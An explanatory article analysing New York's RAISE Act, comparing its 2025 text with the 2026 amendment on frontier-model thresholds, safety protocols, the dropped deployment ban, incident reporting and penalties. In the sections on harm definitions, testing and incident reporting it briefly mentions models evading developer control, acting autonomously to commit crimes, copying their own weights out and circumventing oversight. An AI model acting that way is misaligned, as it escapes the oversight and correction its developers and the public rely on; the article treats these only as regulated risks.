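# New York's RAISE Act: from a ban on unreasonably risky AI models to published safety frameworks

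## How one law came to have two texts

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It aims to lower the chance that such a model contributes to a disaster, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by committing serious crimes with no person in control. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 (the 2025 text), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Three months later she signed another bill, which repealed and replaced every section of the act but kept its name. The new version (the 2026 text) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

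### Frontier models and two kinds of rule

Both texts apply to "frontier models" and set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. The 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in its final print, S6953-B, also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. The 2026 text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S8828, drops the cost requirement.

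Neither text gives a reason for the number. The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical, since a developer can total its computing before anyone has tested the finished model, and the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models. Computing is still a crude proxy for danger, because a smaller model may be dangerous and a larger one harmless. The threshold's main effect is to leave most companies out. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the 2025 text to reach only a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

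A law can bind such companies through conduct rules, which limit what they may do, or through disclosure rules, which require them to publish or report something but leave the underlying choice to them. New York's legislature passed an example of each in the same session as the RAISE Act. One bill forbade landlords to set rents with software that coordinates prices among them. Another let advertisers keep using computer-generated performers if the advertisement disclosed it. The RAISE Act's 2025 text combined the two kinds of rule. A large developer had to publish its safety plan, and it could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage in the billions. The 2026 text contains no such ban on release.

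### How a chapter amendment works

New York's governor can veto a bill, sign it as it stands, or sign it in return for a promise that the legislature will soon change it. The promised change is called a chapter amendment. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, describes the procedure.

The process begins once a bill has passed both houses, often in June. By custom, the legislature holds the bill until the governor asks for it, and she may wait until December if it is contested. The bill dies if she has not acted by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Her office proposes changes, which she negotiates in private with the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs. When they agree, she signs the original bill unchanged and issues a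 memo outlining the changes. In the new year the sponsors introduce a separate bill, with its own number, to make those changes. Both houses pass it, usually between January and March, and the governor signs it. Reinvent Albany says the original bill is the law until she does.

The bargain depends only on the parties keeping their word. But Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had ever failed, and MultiState says no legislature has tried to go back on one.

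The governor has more leverage in these talks. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) reports that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, and had vetoed about one in eight. Democrats had held enough seats to override a veto for three consecutive sessions but had never done so. Lawmakers therefore tend to accept an amendment when the alternative is a veto. In late 2023 Hochul's office got a waiver for farmers added to a ban on the sale of certain pesticides, and a public database removed from a bill meant to identify the owners of limited liability companies. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who sponsored both bills, defended the practice, saying that sponsors can try later to restore what the governor removed.

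### What the legislature dropped before it voted

Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, starts the bill's history on 5 March 2025. The first print of the Senate version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is dated 27 March. It already banned unreasonably risky releases and included two clauses that were later removed.

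The audit clause required a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act. The auditor would see unredacted material, assess the company's internal controls, list any breaches and sign the report. The company had to publish the report, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

The whistleblower clause barred developers from silencing or punishing workers who warned the company or the attorney general of an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, the bill's term for a disaster on the scale just described. Workers needed reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, but the clause protected them even if the company had broken no law. It covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as employees, and a developer that retaliated could owe the worker a penalty of up to $10,000.

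The first print also capped fines differently, at 5 percent of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The 2025 text replaced these shares with flat ceilings of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training.

Both clauses were gone by the final print of 9 June. MultiState attributes the removal of the audit clause to worries about its cost and effectiveness, and notes that an expert working group in California recommended third-party assessment the same week. Bores's office said New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct addressed by the whistleblower clause. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, the Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to the legislative record kept by PolicyRisk.

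Neither S6953-B nor S8828 requires an independent audit, though accounts of the law still mention one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the signed act, lists an annual independent audit among the duties of large developers.

### The bargaining of December 2025

While the RAISE Act was still pending in Albany, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks of their own design. When New York's legislature delivered the RAISE Act on 9 December, Hochul's office responded with a draft modeled on SB 53. The New York politics outlet City & State (2025), which obtained the draft, reported that it crossed out the whole bill and substituted language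 taken almost verbatim from the California law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described the draft the same way two days after delivery, citing people who had reviewed it.

The sponsors had wanted a law stronger than California's SB 53. An anonymous source in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* complained that SB 53, meant as a floor for regulation, would become the ceiling. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the fullest account of the talks, reports that Hochul at first treated her draft as a final offer and that for a time neither side moved. The negotiators had until 19 December, according to The American Prospect, which broke the story.

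The two sides settled that day. The table compares the bill as passed, the governor's draft as The American Prospect and Route Fifty reported it, and the agreed text.

| Point | Bill as passed | Governor's draft | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident to the state | 72 hours | 15 days, unless death is imminent | 72 hours |
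| Highest fine, first and later violations | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million; $3 million |
| Account of safety measures | Testing procedure "in detail" | How the developer "approaches" risks | "In detail", how it "handles" them |

The sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists four gains over California's law: the 72-hour deadline, the duty to describe safety plans in detail, the higher fine for repeat violations and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fees on the developers will pay for the office, which can also write rules. The office is the most substantial of these gains, because the bill as passed had nothing like it.

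The other changes look smaller when compared with the bill that the legislature had approved. That bill already had the 72-hour deadline, and the agreed text applies it to fewer events. Under the 2025 text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the 2026 text, a theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Route Fifty also credits the 2025 text with a duty to report threats a company believes are imminent, but the printed bill has no such duty. It required a report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident "has occurred", and the 2026 text uses the same test. The 2026 text also replaces "approaches" with the firmer verb "handles", but no court has yet ruled on whether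 the new verb requires more.

The sponsors, however, lost the ban on risky releases, and the maximum fines fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed. They also lost the spending test that determined which companies carry the main duties. The 2025 text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, while the 2026 text covers those with annual revenue above $500 million. Route Fifty points out that a company can raise billions from investors and train large models while earning very little, and that the spending test would also have covered Chinese developers with low revenue.

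In the message accompanying her signature, Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Bores told Route Fifty that the deal proved SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling.

Still, the bill she signed on 19 December, as chapter 699 of the laws of 2025, was the one the legislature had passed, including the release ban. Many reports blurred this. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, said in its alert *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that she had signed a "revised version". Morrison Foerster was more exact in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, warning that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

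### Eight days in March 2026

Gounardes introduced the amending bill, S8828, in January 2026. The Senate print is dated 8 January, though a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives 6 January. The Senate passed the bill on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March. The governor received it on 20 March and signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

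The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law on 19 December 2025, which was 19 March 2026. The amendment that postponed it to 2027 did not become law until 27 March. On the plain words of the two acts, then, the 2025 text was in force for eight days, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its $10 million fines.

Several sources support the arithmetic. Berman and Oberfield wrote in December that the law would be enforceable after 90 days. An unofficial copy of one section of the 2025 text, Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026", and Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for the act's entry into force. A separate entry in that database, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has the 2026 text entering into force on 19 March "with grace period", which cannot be right because Hochul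 had not yet signed it. Fisher Phillips had given 1 January 2027 as the effective date from the outset, while Palfreyman (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, was still telling company lawyers in late January to prepare for a date in 2026. Wiley's alert lists both signings, but neither it nor any of the other sources addresses what the law was between 19 and 27 March.

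The wording of S8828 settles the period after that reasonably well. Its section 3, which took effect at once, replaces the ninety-day clause with a start date of 1 January 2027. Its repeal of the 2025 text takes effect on the same day as the 2025 act, so the old article is due to start and be repealed on the same day. The drafting assumes that the 2025 act had not yet taken effect, though by 27 March it apparently had. The state has treated the postponement as valid. As of 3 April 2026, the legislature's online code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists only the new sections, with a note that they take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the lawyers nor the trackers discuss whether a developer could still be held liable for a model it released during the eight days, and none of them mentions any attempt by the attorney general to enforce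 the ban in that time.

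## What the text passed in June 2025 required

The bill that both houses approved in June 2025 runs to five pages in the New York State Senate's final print, S6953-B, and definitions take up more than half of them. The Assembly's version has the same wording, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). All of a large developer's obligations are in one section, § 1421, headed "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use". Most of its clauses concerned documents, but one required safeguards against critical harm, and another banned the deployment of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it.

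### Critical harm

The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways.

One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct by the model itself, "with no meaningful human intervention", that New York's penal law would treat as a crime if a person did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, along with soliciting or aiding them. Because the test was whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it, applying it did not require deciding whether a model can intend anything.

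Both conditions on the model's conduct, autonomy and criminality, had to hold. *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, lists them as alternatives, and on that reading the bill would have covered far more. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the damage would not be critical harm, because the gang's direction is human intervention and a cyberattack is not one of the listed weapons. If the model carried out the same attack on its own, the damage would be critical harm.

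A further sentence limited the developer's responsibility for harm that another person inflicted. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The New York State Senate's second print of the bill, S6953-A, had a looser test, under which harm counted if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it.

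The stricter test mattered most for weapons, because a weapon usually has a human user. If a terrorist group built a pathogen with a model's help, the attorney general might well show that the help was substantial and that better filters would have withheld it. It would be harder to show that the attack was a "probable consequence". A developer can foresee that someone might try this, but few users want to build a weapon, and an attack by any of them may be quite unlikely. Read literally, the condition would exclude many attacks that are improbable but could kill thousands. The ban would not cover them either, since it applied only to risks of critical harm. A court might have read "probable" more loosely, as describing the kind of result that a sensible developer guards against. Courts will probably never have to decide, because the 2026 text omits both "probable consequence" and "substantial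 factor". The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), a comparison of the two states' laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes the omission.

### Which models and companies it covered

A model counted as a frontier model only if it passed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold. The developer calculated the cost by pricing the final training run at the average published rates for cloud computing in the United States when training began, so failed runs, earlier experiments and salaries did not count. The bill's second print had not limited the cost to the final run. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that requiring both thresholds left a loophole, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $99 million would not be covered, and falling hardware prices would make this easier every year. Mowshowitz, relying on estimates by the research group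 Epoch, thought in June 2025 that only xAI's Grok 3 had probably crossed the computing threshold.

A company can also get a highly capable model cheaply through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs. A computing threshold alone would miss most such models, so the bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its parent passed the main test, its own computing cost more than $5 million, and it had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The second print set no minimum cost for distilled models.

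The definition still left out models distilled from already distilled models, because the parent had to pass the main test. It arguably also left out a model that matched its parent in biology but was much weaker elsewhere, although such a model might be just as dangerous. The rule mattered mainly for companies that were already large developers because of their bigger models. A company that only distilled models would have had to spend more than $100 million in total, on models that each cost more than $5 million, to become a large developer.

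Universities were exempt to the extent that they did academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took over its duties. A developer counted as a large developer only after it had finished training a frontier model. The bill's second print had required a newcomer to write a safety plan before training its first frontier model, but the passed text dropped that clause, so no duty applied until that training was finished.

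### The safety and security protocol

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to have a written safety and security protocol. The definition has five parts. The protocol had to:

1. describe reasonable protections and procedures that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out successfully;
2. describe reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access to the models, or misuse of them, that could lead to critical harm, including by sophisticated actors;
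3. describe in detail the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
4. enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act;
5. designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.

The testing requirement was the most specific of these. The procedure had to examine whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user, in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. A model that looks harmless in the laboratory may become dangerous if, for example, someone retrains it to remove its refusals or connects it to software that lets it act on the world. A developer could not have met the requirement just by asking the finished product plain questions.

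The bill did not name a test or set a passing score, but a protocol without a testing procedure would not have met its definition. Mowshowitz joked that a company could write a protocol declaring that it ran no tests and expected everything to be fine, and then wait for its critics or the attorney general to react. That seems to overstate how much the bill allowed.

The second print required more of the protocol. It had to "specify" protections, where the final print uses "describe", and state compliance requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The fourth part of the final definition replaced this second requirement with wording about third-party compliance, which is hard to interpret because no third party had duties to comply with. The wording may be left over from the dropped audit clause.

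### Records, publication and access

The developer also had to implement the protocol, which meant running the tests it described. It had to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of all revisions, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

The developer had to "conspicuously" publish a copy of its safety protocol. The bill gave no other instructions on how to publish it, according to *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The developer could redact the published copy to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or information that state or federal law kept confidential or otherwise controlled. The trade secret ground was potentially the widest. It covered any technical information, including methods and processes, that was valuable because others did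 not know it and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A developer could have argued that much of its testing method qualified.

The developer had to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Both were also entitled, on request, to a fuller copy, from which the developer could remove only what federal law required. Baker McKenzie's summary adds "if requested" to the duty to send the redacted copy, but the bill attached that condition only to the fuller one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), another law firm's summary, gives the right to the fuller copy to the attorney general alone. The clause also includes the division, though it mentions the attorney general twice, apparently by mistake.

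The developer also had to record the specific tests it ran and their results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It had to keep these records for as long as the protocol but did not have to publish them, and no clause let officials see them on request. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, says the bill required companies to publish "risk evaluations" as well as protocols. Of these evaluations, the bill's text required companies to publish only the description of the tests. They could keep the results private until a lawsuit forced their disclosure.

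The developer had to review its protocol every year, taking account of changes in its models' capabilities and in "industry best practices", and publish any material changes to it. It could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in or about these documents.

### The duty to have safeguards

The last duty listed before deployment, in § 1421(1)(e), was to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate duty required a developer to implement its own protocol, but compliance with this clause depended on the risk that remained. A developer could follow its protocol fully and still break the law if the protections in it were too weak to prevent an unreasonable risk.

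The bill does not name a type of mitigation in this clause or any other. To reduce risk, developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to pursue the aims its designers intend, which is called alignment training. They can also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its users, limit who has access, or guard its weights against theft. The bill refers only to "safeguards", "protections" and "procedures" and, in the causation test, to "alternative design", "security measures" and "safety protocols". Its cybersecurity provision lists only the categories "administrative, technical, and physical".

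The bill came closest to addressing alignment in its testing requirement, which made developers examine whether a model could evade their control. If so, the developer was free to choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or leaving its training unchanged and keeping it away from tools it could use to do damage.

Mowshowitz welcomed the bill's "maximum flexibility", but that flexibility meant a developer could not know in advance which measures would satisfy a court. The bill came closest to an outside benchmark in the annual review, which referred to industry best practices. If every other developer filtered questions about making pathogens, one that did not would have had trouble arguing that its safeguards were appropriate.

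### The ban on deployment

The next clause, § 1421(2), forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer had to hold the model back if the remaining risk was unreasonable, regardless of what it had published or which safeguards it had installed. MultiState and Mowshowitz both describe the bill as mainly a transparency measure, and most of its clauses did concern transparency. Hunton's summary, however, lists the ban first, separately from the duties to document and disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also lists the ban first among the differences between the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 (the TFAIA), which has no such ban.

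The ban depended in practice on the protocol's tests, which had to evaluate whether the model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", the same phrase the ban used. A developer would therefore have tested the model, added safeguards and retested if the results were bad, and deployed it only when the remaining risk looked acceptable. The developer's records would then have been evidence in any lawsuit. They would have helped the attorney general if the developer had released the model despite bad results, or the developer if thorough tests had gone well.

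The attorney general could argue that a developer had misjudged a model's risk, because the ban did not depend on the developer's own conclusion. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a ban on releasing a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk, but those words are not in the bill. If they were, a developer that tested badly, or not at all, could have escaped the ban by never concluding that its model was dangerous.

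The Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban "strict liability", a term for rules that make a defendant liable however careful it was. The label is only partly accurate. The text did not require the attorney general to prove that the developer knew of the risk or intended harm. But a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, and a developer's precautions would have affected that finding by lowering the risk.

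The bill called for "reasonable" protections, "appropriate" safeguards and no "unreasonable" risk, but it did not define these words or give any agency the power to write rules explaining them, so judges would have had to decide their meaning case by case. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. By that test, a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 billion loss would justify spending up to $100,000 on a safeguard that removed it. But nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The bill also did not settle whether a model's benefits could outweigh its risks, or whether a court should ignore dangers that similar models already on the market had created.

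The sponsor's announcement mentions OpenAI's finding that its newest model could help experts plan how to recreate a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being useful to novices too. An expert may manage much of that planning without a model, and filters may stop most novices, but one successful attack could kill far more than 100 people. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether releasing such a model creates an unreasonable risk.

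The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over what "unreasonable risk" means. Legally, the courts would have decided that, because the attorney general could only sue. But no one else could bring a case, so the attorney general would have chosen which risks the courts considered. If a court had struck down the ban, the act's severability clause would have kept the other duties in force.

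### A developer's own use

The bill defined "deploy" more broadly than the word's usual meaning. It covered using a frontier model or making one "foreseeably available" to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This included a developer's own use of its model, as well as selling access to it or publishing its weights. Mowshowitz explains deployment as giving access to a third party, which leaves out the developer's own use.

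The definition of deployment excepted training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state laws. Any other use by a company's own staff counted as deployment, even if no customer had access. The company needed the protocol and the safeguards before that first use, and the ban applied to the use too. Companies may use such models internally to, for example, automate research and development, speed up critical business processes and handle sensitive proprietary data, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They warn that unclear scope in the 2025 rules on frontier AI could let internal systems escape oversight.

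Research is the hardest case under the 2025 text. The exception for evaluation covers "the frontier model or other frontier models", while the exception for development covers only "the frontier model". Suppose a company uses its best model to write code and run experiments for its successor. On a close reading, the company is not developing the model it is using, so the development exception does not apply and the use is a deployment. The company could reply that both models belong to one line of development, especially if the new one starts from the old one's weights. The bill has no rule for separating one model from the next.

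Section 1424 also limited the act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That would have covered any model sold nationwide, but not one that a California company used only in its offices in that state, unless staff or computers in New York were involved.

It is also unclear what the ban required if a developer learned only after release that its model was more dangerous than tests had shown. Developers had to have safeguards in place "before deploying" a model. The ban could also have covered later conduct if each day of offering the model to the public counted as deploying it. The phrase "make available" allows that reading because it can describe a continuing act. The only express duty to reassess the risk was the annual review of the protocol.

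### Reporting safety incidents

A large developer had to report every "safety incident" affecting a frontier model to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Any known case of critical harm was a safety incident. Four other kinds of event qualified if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model's acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
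- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to a model;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

The condition about evidence kept the list from covering everyday faults, such as a model doing something its user did not ask for or a person using someone else's account. A developer would not have had to report a chatbot's unprompted remark, but it probably would have had to report a model that copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer judged first whether the evidence was strong enough, which gave it some room to play down a troubling event, though it risked a fine if a court later disagreed.

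The report was due within 72 hours and had to give the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Some critics complained that the deadline would distract a company during a crisis. Mowshowitz replied with a two-sentence sample report about someone gaining unauthorized access to a model, and pointed out that companies commonly have the same 72 hours to report a cybersecurity breach. A report that short would not have been much of a burden, but it would also have given officials little information, and the bill gave them no right to a fuller account. The bill also did not require the company or the state to inform the public.

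Unlike the ban, the reporting duty applied whether or not the developer had deployed the model. If a model escaped its developer's control during testing, for example, the developer had to report the event.

### Penalties and injunctions

Only the attorney general could sue to enforce the act; private citizens could not, though the bill left their rights under other laws untouched. Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not define what counted as a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company that kept a dangerous model on the market for a year would have broken the ban once or many times.

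These sums were modest for these companies. A large developer had by definition spent more than $100 million on computing, so the maximum fine for a first violation was less than a tenth of what it had spent. The fines also did not grow with the damage, as Mowshowitz notes, so an incident that cost billions would have carried the same maximum fine as a failure to publish the protocol.

The final print dropped two provisions against evading liability that had been in the second print. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. The other would have required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability. The final print also added a sentence preserving a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

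The attorney general could also ask for an injunction or a declaration. For a company with billions in revenue at stake, an injunction would have been the more serious threat, because a court could have ordered it to publish its protocol, add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market. The attorney general could sue over a plainly inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed.

The attorney general, however, would have had to know about a dangerous release in time to stop it. The developer had to send in its redacted protocol before deployment, but it did not have to submit its test results or wait for approval. The audit clause had been removed, so no outsider had to check the tests either. The developer itself would have decided first whether the ban applied to its model, and a lawsuit would most likely have come only after the model was in use.

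## What the amended text requires instead

S8828, the bill that replaced the 2025 text, mainly requires the largest developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk and then follow it. It sets no limit on how risky a model may be when a company releases it. The New York State Senate's print is nine pages long, and much of the added length covers reporting procedures, a registration requirement and the powers of DIGIT, a state office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

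### Two classes of developer

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to register, publish a framework and send summaries of internal risks to the state. Every frontier developer has to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

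Smaller developers face no fine for violating their duties, however, because the section on penalties applies only "where a large frontier developer" breaks a rule. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a serious incident would violate the act but owe no fine under it.

The duties can begin earlier than under the 2025 text, which applied to a company only once it had finished training a frontier model. Under S8828, a company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model.

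The computing total now includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to train a model further after the original run. The law firm Cooley compares the two texts in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and warns that this further training could push a model over the threshold. It also advises companies that modify other firms' models to check whether the act covers them. The act probably does not cover most of these companies, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing.

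The amended text drops two of the old text's precautions against evasion. A model distilled from a frontier model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes the threshold, however capable it is. A company that buys a frontier model no longer takes over the seller's duties, so it is not a frontier developer unless it has trained such a model itself.

### Catastrophic risk

The framework and the reports all depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

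- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The casualty figure is about half the 2025 text's. The item on evading control is new, and it applies whether or not the model's conduct would be a crime. The list of crimes is much shorter, though, and omits crimes such as arson and manslaughter that the 2025 text's broader test would have included.

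A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. Like the 2025 text, this one therefore excludes the gang that directs a model step by step through a $2 billion attack. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If copies of a model emptied accounts at hundreds of banks over a year, the developer could argue that no single theft came near $1 billion.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The exclusion for public information could matter most in biology, where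 a developer may argue that its model only repeats what textbooks contain. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered public facts into a working plan, because the text leaves unclear whether the plan is "substantially similar" to its sources.

### The framework's ten subjects

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten matters:

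1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations according to the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
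5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes;
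10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, so breaching the framework violates the act. How much this constrains the developer depends on what the framework commits it to, which a later section discusses.

### Mitigations

Matters 2 to 4 describe a procedure. Suppose a company decides that a model crosses a threshold if it gives a novice substantial help toward making a known pathogen. The company tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company adds the mitigations its framework prescribes, such as filters on biological questions and identity checks on customers. A committee then reviews whether the mitigations work well enough to release the model. The company chooses the threshold, the test, the mitigations and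 the committee.

The 2025 text also left the choice of safeguards to the developer, but they had to be good enough to prevent an unreasonable risk. S8828 drops that standard and requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy" of its mitigations, without defining adequacy. If two companies found the same dangerous ability in their models, one might add several layers of protection and the other only a warning in its terms of use. The attorney general would have trouble showing that either had broken the law if each had described its response in detail and followed it.

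Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a practitioner named Borgia, who sees "a lot of similarities" between the framework and the old protocol but more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation in the framework. That is a fair description of the subjects covered. The 2025 text did not use "mitigation" as a heading for what developers must plan, and it did not require them to set thresholds or explain their release decisions. But it did specify what the tests had to examine, whereas S8828 lets the developer decide what to test for.

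Like its predecessor, the amended text specifies almost no kinds of mitigation. Only the protection of weights has its own entry, which covers only "unreleased" weights. The entry on thresholds refers to a model's "capabilities", so a framework could focus on what a model can do and say little about what it tends to do. Training a model not to deceive its developers, for example, concerns its tendencies, and would fit most naturally in a framework's account of models that circumvent oversight.

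The entry on third parties also requires less than it may seem to. A developer must describe in detail how it handles "using" them, but the text sets no minimum number of outside tests and does not require the testers to be independent. A developer might describe a practice of calling in outside experts only when its own staff are uncertain. A company that never used third parties would have more difficulty, since it would have no practice to describe. The text probably assumes some outside assessment and leaves its extent to the company.

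The attorney general can enforce the phrase "in detail." The act penalizes a failure to publish a "compliant" document, so the state could sue over a framework of general assurances even if the company had kept every one of them. That suit would be over the framework's lack of detail, however. In the act's opening findings, the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no later section makes due care a duty.

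### Changes and redactions

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 2025 text set no deadline for publishing changes and did not require reasons. A written justification lets outsiders criticize a company's reasons for loosening its rules. But the clause does not require advance notice, and no official has to approve the change. A company could apparently relax a mitigation on 1 March, start selling a new model, and not publish its justification until 31 March.

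Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted material for five years. The duty to explain redactions is new, but officials no longer have a right to see the redacted passages on request. DIGIT may write rules on additional reporting, and the section on rules mentions "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office" as a possibility, so some of this access could return.

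### Internal use

"Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company does not deploy a model by using it internally. A company's use of its best model to build the next one, a hard case under the 2025 text, is now easier to settle because it is internal use and the rules on internal use apply.

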